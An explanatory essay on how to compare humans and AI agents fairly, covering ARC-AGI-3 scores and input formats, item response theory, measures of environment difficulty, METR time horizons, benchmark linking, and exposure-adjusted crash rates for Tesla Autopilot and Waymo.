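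Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Systems with limited computing power still do much worse. Competition rules allow nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. Under those rules, an agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) scored 16.53% on hidden games. The winner of the competition's first milestone had scored 1.21%.

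### Pictures and numbers

People saw the games as coloured pictures, while ARC Prize's official setup gave models each frame as a grid of numbers. A person who had to find a wall among 4,096 numbers would probably play badly too. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize still concluded that the format was not what limited models, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with the same kind of input. That result shows that a model can solve a game in this format, but not how much the format lowers the score of a model that has no special strategy for the game.

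Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of a public game in different forms. With a number grid, the model used between 200 and 300 actions and never finished. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. The human baseline was about 10. However, Banwait ran only one trial on one level, and reported ranges where a single trial should give exact counts. The result justifies a larger experiment but doesn't establish the size of the effect.

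*VISTA* provides better evidence. In it, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on all 25 public games and improved its harness one step at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the harness | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official setup with number grids | 13.33% |
| Images replace the number grids | 47.32% |
| More actions and time | 51.66% |
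| One continuous conversation | 65.82% |
| Two files for notes, with advice on using them | 70.05% |
| The model can look again at any earlier frame | 94.10% |
| The model can read exact pixel values | 99.00% |

When the model had little help, replacing the number grids with images more than tripled its score. When Han and colleagues put number grids back into the finished harness, which gave the model good tools for examining the game, it did about as well as with images, though it used slightly more actions and more than twice as much text and image data. The effect of the format therefore depended on the model's tools, so adding a fixed number of points to a score would not correct for it.

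With the same harness, Opus 5 scored 100% and used 7,302 actions, compared with a human reference of 17,135. When the researchers redrew the games in three dimensions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 84.12% and it used 20,640 actions. People played only the flat version, so we can't tell whether they would have handled the change better.

*DiG-bench* (2026) gave both people and a model text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of the grids. It did not find the human advantage in efficiency seen in the original games, which suggests that part of that advantage came from seeing the games. But the conversion may have made the games harder for people as well as easier for the model, and the text versions could not exactly reproduce inherently spatial puzzles.

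A test can be fair without giving people and models the same format. To find out whether a model can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, it makes sense to present the game in a form the model can read well, since poor input could hide its ability. But if the aim is to find out whether the model can replace a person who works from a screen, the test should require it to read the screen too.

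### How unfamiliar the games really are

Han and colleagues acknowledge that both of the main models they used came out after the public games did, so the training data may have included the games. Their perfect score is therefore much weaker evidence of learning than a similar score on hidden games would be.

Hidden games prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which use static coloured-grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's usual numbering of colours while solving one of these puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned the benchmark or explained the numbers.

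The Decoder raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 beat its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't show what Anthropic used in training.

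If a model has practiced a lot on similar games, a good score shows that it can learn another game of this type quickly, which is a narrower achievement than learning an unfamiliar kind of task. The score would still be meaningful, since people who play many puzzle games presumably get better at new ones too, and ARC Prize didn't exclude them.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove a system was one. It says the games are narrow in scope and format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

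The same move in the same situation always has the same result. The game waits while the player thinks, and the player can undo many mistakes or erase them by restarting the level. ARC Prize aimed for games that a person could solve in about 20 minutes, so the games don't test whether an agent can keep learning over weeks, or notice that a goal it has pursued for days is no longer worthwhile. Testing agents on more hidden games of the same kind would not show whether good scores predict success at real work.

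## Can scores from tests of unequal difficulty be put on one scale?

People and agents often can't take the same test. Nobody could steer MuJoCo's humanoid by setting its 17 torques, and researchers comparing old scores from different tests can rarely retest the people who earned them. But if we know how difficult each test was, we may be able to correct the scores, as we could adjust the two runners' times for mud and gradient.

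### Ability and difficulty in the same units

Exam designers have worked on this problem for decades with item response theory. It assumes that a test-taker's chance of getting a question (an "item") right depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P, the chance of a correct answer, is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

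Suppose an agent gets 90% on a test whose items all have difficulty −1, and a person gets 60% on a test whose items all have difficulty 2. We can rearrange the formula to find their abilities:

ability = difficulty + ln(P / (1 − P))

- Agent: −1 + ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 1.2
- Person: 2 + ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 2.4

The person is more able, so the raw scores rank the two in the wrong order. The model also predicts that if they swapped tests, the agent would get about 31% on the hard one and the person about 97% on the easy one. If the agent got 60% on the hard test, we would know that the difficulty values or the model were wrong.

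Real items differ in more than difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, describes a common version with three values for each item:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − b)))

The difficulty is now b. The slope a shows how sharply the item separates people just below that level from people just above it, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Accounting for guessing can change ability estimates a lot. If someone gets 40% on a test with four options per question, their estimated ability under the Rasch model is 0.4 units below the test's difficulty. With c set to 25% and a to 1, it is 1.4 units below.

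Hernández-Orallo points out that estimating an item's difficulty is circular, because it requires test-takers of known ability, and measuring their ability requires items of known difficulty. Psychologists began with informal judgements of both and refined them over successive rounds of testing. The resulting difficulties describe how hard the items are for people like those who took the tests.

### How exam boards link two papers

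The Rasch formula depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of its predictions. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. If an exam board analyses two papers separately, a score of 1.0 on the ability scale for Paper A may not represent the same ability as 1.0 on the scale for Paper B.

The board can solve this by putting some of the same questions in both papers. Suppose the shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.3 on A's scale and −0.4 on B's. The questions are identical, so the difference of 0.7 must come from the scales' different zero points, and the board can add 0.7 to every ability and difficulty on B's scale. The board can also have some of the same candidates sit both papers. If their average ability is 0.7 lower on B's scale, the correction is the same, as long as they didn't get tired or learn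 anything between papers.

Without shared questions or shared candidates, a low average on Paper B could mean that the paper was harder or that the candidates were weaker. The board can't tell which unless it has some other reason to think the two groups were equally able.

If the same agents took a test that people can't take and one that people have taken, their scores could link the two tests. Comparing agents with people would still depend on tasks that both groups attempted, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, because no test-taker belongs to both groups. Those games are now a poor link for the best models because they score near 100%, which doesn't show how far their ability exceeds the games' difficulty.

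### When the order of difficulty differs

Shared questions link two groups only if the questions are in the same order of difficulty for both, with about the same gaps between them. Suppose a household robot and a group of people attempt two tasks:

| Task | People who succeed | Robot's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a shirt | 90% | 10% |
| Multiply two eight-digit numbers in one minute | 10% | 90% |

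If we use the shirt task as the link, people come out 4.4 units more able than the robot, but if we use the multiplication task, the robot comes out ahead by the same amount. If we use both, the two groups come out equal, which describes neither well. Adding more tasks of these two kinds doesn't help, because the result then depends on the ratio of laundry to arithmetic, which is set by whoever chooses the tasks.

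Exam designers call this problem differential item functioning. They look for questions on which one group, such as people with a different first language, does worse than other people of the same overall ability. They can drop a few such questions because the rest still provide a link.

There may not be enough left to do this with people and machines. Hernández-Orallo notes that machines easily do many things that people find very hard, and vice versa. For example, when the Atari game Freeway was altered so that the cars stood still, people's scores doubled, while DQN's fell to zero. The altered game was easier than the original for people and harder for the agent, so no single pair of difficulties can describe the two versions for both groups.

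Researchers could drop every task like this and link the groups through the remaining tasks. The resulting scale might be valid, but only for the kinds of task on which people and agents resemble each other, so it would leave out many of the differences that make the comparison interesting.

### Guessing policies at random

Another approach is to work out difficulty from the environment itself, without test results from people or trained agents. Several researchers have done this by asking how hard it is to find a policy that does well. The environment's complexity is a bad guide to difficulty, since MuJoCo's physics is complex but simple controllers can walk in it.

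In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) created 10,000 neural networks with random weights for each of three small network designs. They ran each network 20 times on a task, with no training, and looked at how the scores were spread.

In CartPole, where an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the random networks of the simplest design solved the task. At a 3% success rate, finding a solution would take about 33 guesses on average, and the chance of finding one within 100 guesses is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. A high score on CartPole is therefore very weak evidence that an agent has learned anything difficult. In Pendulum, by contrast, the best random network averaged −635, far below the −140 that counts as a solution.

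The spread of scores also gives some idea of why a task is hard. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Most random networks got the lowest possible score, so a learner starting from one of them would have no hint about which changes help.

Oller and colleagues tested only five small control tasks and left open how well their method predicts the performance of learning algorithms. Guessing is also hard to extend to the large networks that play Atari from pixels.

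Hernández-Orallo had earlier proposed a similar measure that uses short programs in place of networks. On this view, an environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it:

difficulty = log₂(number of policies to sample for an even chance of a near-best result)

The sampling favours shorter programs. If we vary how close the result must be to the best, we get a "response curve" for the environment, which shows the expected reward at each level of ability. It resembles the curve for an exam question, but it is based on a population of programs instead of candidates.

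He tried this on a ring of 21 cells that switch between 0 and 1 according to a fixed rule. The agent moves around the ring, can change the cell it is on, and earns more reward when more 1s are nearby. With 1,900 random programs, the difficulty ranged from 4.9 under the easiest of four rules to 8.9 under the hardest, or about 30 to 480 policies. The rules that produce the most complex patterns were not always the hardest for the agent, which supports the distinction between complexity and difficulty.

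But the results depended heavily on the number of programs. With 9,500 programs, the difficulty under the hardest rule rose from 8.9 to 12.4, probably in part because the larger sample contained a better policy, which raised the standard for a near-best result. When he accepted results up to a quarter of the way from the best reward to the average, the same rule went from the easiest of the four to the second most difficult. Difficulties were more stable when he accepted results within 5% or 10%.

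Hernández-Orallo did not test whether his measure predicts how long a learning agent takes. He acknowledges that a real learner would usually modify a policy that partly works, while his measure assumes that the learner keeps drawing new ones.

### Policy information capacity

A wide spread of scores can come from luck. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, therefore ask how much we learn about the score by knowing which policy is playing:

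capacity = H(score) − average H(score, given the policy)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. Suppose we toss a coin to choose between two policies, and each game ends in either a win or a loss.

| What the two policies do | H(score) | Average H(score, given the policy) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always wins, the other always loses | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Each wins half the time by luck | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
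| Both always lose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner can improve by comparing the two policies only in the first row, so a task with a high capacity should be easier to learn.

This measure treats control over bad scores the same as control over good ones. A second version, policy-optimal information capacity, replaces the score with whether the attempt counts as a success. An attempt counts as a success with probability exp((score − best score) / η), and Furuta and colleagues choose η to maximize the capacity.

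They tested both versions on 12 control tasks, including CartPole and the MuJoCo humanoid. For each task they used 56 combinations of network design and starting weights, with 1,000 random networks per combination and 1,000 attempts per network. They compared the results with the average normalised scores of a range of trained agents. The second version did better than the original capacity. Its correlation with the trained agents' scores was 0.81, against 0.37 for the variance of the random networks' scores, a measure close to Oller and colleagues' approach.

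A correlation of 0.81 is impressive for a method that requires no training, but with only 12 tasks the true value could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.9. The result also depends on the choice of random policies, and the researchers measured the capacity only at the start of learning. The method could give misleading results for a task that starts easy and becomes difficult halfway through.

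### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define difficulty as roughly how many moves ahead an agent has to search before it can judge each position by playing on at random. They base this on a simple procedure:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. Try each sequence m times, and finish the game with random actions each time.
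3. Choose the first action of the sequence with the highest average score, and repeat from the next position.

If there are A possible actions, the effective horizon is

H = k + log_A(m)

with k and m chosen to make H as small as possible while the procedure still has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. In a game of T steps, the procedure needs T² × A^H steps of experience.

For example, a game might have 50 steps and three possible actions at each step. If looking one action ahead and finishing the game at random 27 times for each action is enough, H is 1 + 3 = 4, and the procedure needs 50² × 3⁴ = 202,500 steps. An agent would need about 10^25 steps in the worst game of this length, where only one sequence of actions earns any reward.

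To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues had to list every state that could occur in 155 environments, including shortened Atari games, small grid worlds, and levels from Procgen, a collection of computer-generated games. They then trained PPO and DQN on each environment for five million steps.

In 104 of the environments, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that led to the best average result under random play. PPO found the best policy in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. These results suggest that many popular test environments are much easier than their length implies.

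The number of steps calculated from the effective horizon correlated at 0.81 with the number PPO needed and at 0.74 with the number DQN needed. It was typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, so it ranks environments better than it predicts training times. It was also 86% accurate at predicting whether each algorithm would succeed at all, whereas always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. This improvement is real but somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off that best fitted these results.

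The measure was worse at predicting the effect of adding rewards for partial progress. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

The first study covered only environments without chance events. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added a 25% chance that the environment would repeat the previous action. Agents could still play almost perfectly in more than half of the environments by using the average results of random play. A new learning algorithm based on this idea solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

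Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment's states, which cannot be built for full-length Atari games or for real settings such as a city street. The measure also ignores generalisation, in which an agent uses what worked in one state when it reaches a similar one.

None of these measures captures how difficult an environment is for a person. Hiding the visual cues in Dubey and colleagues' platform game made people far slower, but a measure based only on states, actions and rewards would assign both versions the same difficulty. Such measures can be used to compare tests for one type of agent, or to show that a test is too easy to be informative. To place a person on the same scale, we would need a population of policies that start with the knowledge people have, such as what a ladder is.

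### Human time as a yardstick

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to people and AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. In simplified form it is:

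P = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. The slope s measures how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a horizon of two hours and s is 0.6, it should succeed at 77% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, so the agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

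We can estimate a horizon well only if the test includes enough tasks longer than that horizon. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people eight hours, there are 20 of them, and an agent solves 16. Using only those tasks and the same slope, we would estimate its horizon at about 40 hours. Solving one fewer task would lower the estimate to 28 hours, and solving one more would raise it to 59. The estimate also depends on the success rate falling as fast beyond eight hours as it does below, which we can't check with these tasks.

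*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current set of tasks. The estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%.

Measured task length also depends on which people are timed. A programmer may take ten minutes to fix a bug in software they wrote, while an equally skilled programmer who is new to the code takes two hours. If METR timed the second programmer, an agent that can fix the bug appears to have handled a two-hour task rather than a ten-minute one. METR mainly uses the times of people who succeeded, so a task that most people fail may look no harder than one that everyone finishes in the same time. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline has a similar problem.

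More basically, the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. This seems broadly true within software, since the curves fit. Elsewhere there are exceptions, such as copying a long table, which takes people hours but is easy for agents, or folding a shirt, which takes seconds but is hard for them. We can therefore infer little from a two-hour horizon in software about two-hour tasks in a kitchen.

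Human completion times define this scale, but people's own performance still has to be measured to place them on it. People have time horizons too, since a person can fail a two-hour task. To measure them, METR would have to count failed attempts and plot each group's success rate against task length, as it does for agents. It would also be better for one group to set the task times and another to take the test, so that people aren't judged by a standard they helped set.

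### Linking AI benchmarks

Other researchers have linked existing tests of AI systems, known as benchmarks, in much the same way that exam boards link papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so that the remaining ones could serve as shared candidates. They then fitted this formula:

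score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty, and each model has a single capability value. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability was then 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%.

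The method makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same benchmark. It also avoids the limits of a single test, which may be too hard for an old model and too easy for a new one. Ho and colleagues found that their capabilities predicted METR's time horizons well, explaining 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the typical figure was 62%. Their conversion is:

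time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, close to the 214 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

Some of the estimates are less reliable. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. Many scores also came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the choice of harness can affect a score.

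The researchers acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The shirt-and-multiplication problem therefore occurs in a mild form even among AI systems built in similar ways.

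Adding a person to the calculation as if they were the 180th model could produce a nonsensical result. Suppose an ordinary adult gets 95% on WinoGrande. The formula gives them a capability of 2.9, higher than GPT-5's. If the same adult gets nothing right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their estimated capability falls far below GPT-5's. The final estimate would be a compromise that depends on how many benchmarks of each type they took.

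Existing human scores would make this worse, because one benchmark may report results from specialists and another from people recruited online. An average across them might not describe any real person. Researchers would need to give the same people several of the benchmarks and check how well a single number for each person predicts their scores. A narrower scale, such as one for programming, would have a better chance of working for both humans and AI models. Converting capabilities to time horizons doesn't solve the problem, because it gives models a score in units of human time without measuring any person's ability.

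### Scales of task demands

We may be able to handle differing orders of difficulty by scoring several abilities separately instead of using a single number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes rubrics, or written scoring guides, for rating how much a task demands of different general abilities. Applying the rubrics to common AI benchmarks gives a profile of demands for each question, and an AI system's results on those questions give a profile of its strength in the same abilities.

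Scales like these remove the contradiction between the shirt and the multiplication. Folding a shirt might need level 4 dexterity and level 0 arithmetic, while the multiplication needs level 0 dexterity and level 4 arithmetic. A robot with level 1 dexterity and level 5 arithmetic should then fail at the first and succeed at the second, and a typical person should do the opposite. We can't tell from these profiles which of them is more able overall, but we can tell which should be better at folding shirts.

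The difficulty of an ordinary exam question depends on who took the exam, so a benchmark can look easy just because newer models have taken it. The level of demand comes from the rubric, so it doesn't change when a better model appears. *General Scales* reports that the levels can also predict an AI system's success on questions from new tasks and benchmarks, which is a much stronger test than explaining existing scores.

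In principle, researchers could place people on the same scales by giving them questions with known demands and finding the level at which they succeed half the time on each ability. The paper describes its levels as not specific to any population of systems, but this alone doesn't show that they work equally well for people. A rubric can miss something that makes a task hard for only one group. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with pictures than with number grids, although the rules were the same. A rubric that covered only the reasoning would give both formats the same level.

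To check, researchers could measure the profiles of people and agents on one set of tasks and then give both groups a new set. If people and agents with the same profile succeeded about equally often on the new tasks, the scales would measure the same thing in both groups. If people consistently did better than agents with the same profile, the rubrics would be missing a demand that people meet more easily than agents do.

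## How can real-world records earned under different conditions be compared?

Real-world records, such as all the crashes a group of drivers had over several years, are hard to compare because each driver drove in different road, weather and traffic conditions. But researchers can adjust for exposure, meaning the amount and kind of conditions behind a record, such as miles driven on each type of road.

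Suppose people and an automated driver have the following crash rates. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Crashes per million miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles in cities | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 4 | 40% | 2.8 |
| Agent | 1.2 | 5 | 90% | 1.58 |

The agent's overall rate is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.58. The agent looks 44% safer than people, although it crashes more often than they do on both kinds of road. Its overall rate is low because it drives mostly on motorways, where everyone crashes less.

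We can correct for this by calculating how often people would crash if they split their miles as the agent does:

adjusted human rate = sum over all conditions of (agent's share of miles × human crash rate)

This gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.3, so the agent is about 22% worse than people.

We could also give the agent the human mix of roads. Its rate would then be 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 5, or 3.48, which is 24% higher than the human rate of 2.8. The two results are close here, but they measure different things. We adjust the human rate to find out whether the agent is safer than people where it drives now, and the agent's rate to estimate what would happen if it took over all human driving. The second estimate requires the agent's crash rate in every condition that people face, so reweighting alone can't produce it if the agent has never driven in snow.

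### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but a person must supervise it at all times. From 2018 to early 2021, Tesla's quarterly safety reports showed an average of 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than when people drove with only safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, tested how much of this gap came from differences in the roads.

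A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. Tesla did not publish separate crash rates by road type, so he used a ratio from a large study that recorded ordinary drivers in their own cars. Those drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

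In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported the equivalent of 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles. Goodall's adjustment works like this:

1. Call the freeway rate r, so the rate on other roads is 2.01r. Then 0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 23.9, which makes r about 22.3.
2. The rate on other roads is therefore about 44.9.
3. Ordinary drivers did 28% of their miles on freeways. With that mix, the Autopilot rate is 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6.

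The rate for manual driving barely changes after the same steps, going from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters it shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot's rate is worse than manual driving's.

The remaining 10% is too uncertain to count as a benefit. Goodall had to assume that the ratio of 2.01 also held for Teslas, and much of the data on road use came from around Boston. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off before they change lanes or leave the freeway, which are risky moments, so Autopilot may be used for the easier miles even on the same road. In *A Note on Tesla’s Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, also from 2023, Goodall adds that Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022. His analysis shows that Tesla's figures were weak evidence for a large benefit, though it doesn't show that Autopilot is useless.

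Comparing Teslas with the general public would require further adjustments. Tesla owners are mostly middle-aged or older, and fewer than 1% are under 25, the age group that crashes most. Goodall estimated that Tesla's crash rates would be about 11% higher if its drivers had the same age mix as American drivers overall. He could not complete the comparison because it was unclear how severe an incident had to be before Tesla counted it as a crash.

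### What counts as a crash

This problem is worse for driverless cars. Until June 2025, US rules required their operators to report almost any contact that caused damage, including a scraped undercarriage. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, use a national estimate that the police never hear about 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes. Correcting for this is simple:

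estimated crashes = reported crashes / (1 − share not reported)

Correcting for unreported crashes multiplies the count of human drivers' injury crashes by about 1.5 and their damage-only crashes by 2.5. The true share of crashes that go unreported may vary from city to city.

For the mildest crashes, the comparison depends on how thoroughly crashes are detected. Kusano and colleagues found two human baselines for crashes of any severity in San Francisco: 10.5 per million miles from police records corrected for unreported crashes, and 64.9 from sensors in a fleet of mostly ride-hailing cars. They concluded that comparisons at this level were inconclusive, which seems right given the sixfold difference between the baselines. More serious crashes allow a better comparison because people are less likely to overlook or hide them.

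Both records also have to use the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so researchers should count crashed human-driven cars rather than crashes. The robotaxi company Waymo notes on its safety data page that the US figures for 2022 were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing robotaxis with the first figure would make them look much worse.

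### Matching Waymo's miles with human miles

Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving in the same counties. They included only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, because Waymo's driverless service did not use freeways at the time. Waymo's cars were in 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, 55% fewer than the 4.68 for human drivers.

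Even within one county, a robotaxi may spend its time on different streets from the average driver. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for this by applying the weighting from our invented example to small areas of the map instead of road types. If 5% of Waymo's miles are in a particular area, the human crash rate there gets a 5% weight in the human baseline. Busy areas tend to have higher crash rates, so the baseline rises if Waymo does more of its driving there.

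In 2025 Waymo's researchers applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026.

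| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Adjusted human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The human baseline predicts 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes it predicts 169, and Waymo had 88. The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes makes sense because a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

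These figures are matched by location but not by time of day, because the public data give human mileage only as a yearly average. This could be unfair to Waymo if its cars drive more at night, when people crash more often. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses a new source of mileage data to account for this. After matching location, day and hour, Waymo (2026) reports 359 fewer injury crashes than expected over 127 million miles, 189 of them between 8 pm and 4 am. Waymo's advantage therefore didn't come from driving at safer times.

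Anyone can download Waymo's crash list and its mileage in each area and repeat the calculation. But Waymo's own staff chose the baselines and corrections, so an independent study using a different method is valuable.

### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published such a study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It removed minor incidents from the driverless cars' record rather than trying to estimate how many human crashes went unreported.

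They started with 1,692 reports that operators had filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, along with two that had unusable descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They aimed to ignore the vehicle's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

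| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Total | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

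We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's rate there 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. The total is much more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% below the human rate.

The mix of cities hardly affects Waymo's overall advantage here. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, while people's miles were spread differently over the four areas, so the total could have had the same problem as our invented example. But weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles lowers the human total only from 4.06 to 3.84, and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%.

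Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers in the same urban areas, on the same types of road and, except for 2021, over the same period. They could not match the streets within each area, the time of day or the type of vehicle, although passenger vehicles account for over 90% of human miles in cities. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests the two groups drove on quite different streets, but without mileage for each speed limit we can't tell which group's streets were easier.

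Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of those marked maybe and 16% of those marked no. They counted every maybe against Waymo, so they probably overstated its crash rate slightly. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage and for most descriptions of its crashes.

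### Two baselines for San Francisco

Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues' figures for injury crashes there imply a 76% reduction. Both reductions are large, but the studies' estimates of the human crash rate differ far more than these percentages suggest.

| Human baseline for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles |
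|---|---|
| Whole urban area, police-reported (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.27 |
| San Francisco county, police-reported (Kusano and colleagues) | 3.98 |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 |
| Waymo's current baseline, also weighted by where its cars drive | 6.71 |

The biggest jump comes with the change of area. The urban area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco during the institute's study. If the city's streets are much riskier, the institute's baseline was too low, and the 35% reduction it found in all police-reportable crashes understates Waymo's advantage there. The years and vehicle types also differ between the rows, so we can't attribute the whole jump to geography.

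*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles is not enough to make a comparison valid, because the baseline, operating conditions and geography also matter. In San Francisco, those choices change the human crash rate fivefold. Waymo does better than human drivers under all of them, which is more convincing than any single percentage.

### Empty cars and newer cars

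A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt when it crashes. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Crashes caused only property damage in 81% of cases when the car was empty and 55% when it was occupied.

Empty cars explain some of the difference between Waymo's injury rate and the human rate, but not most of it. If we treat crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both sides, Waymo's rate is about 75% below the human rate. It would be about 66% below if the crashes with empty cars had injured someone as often as the others did. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes.

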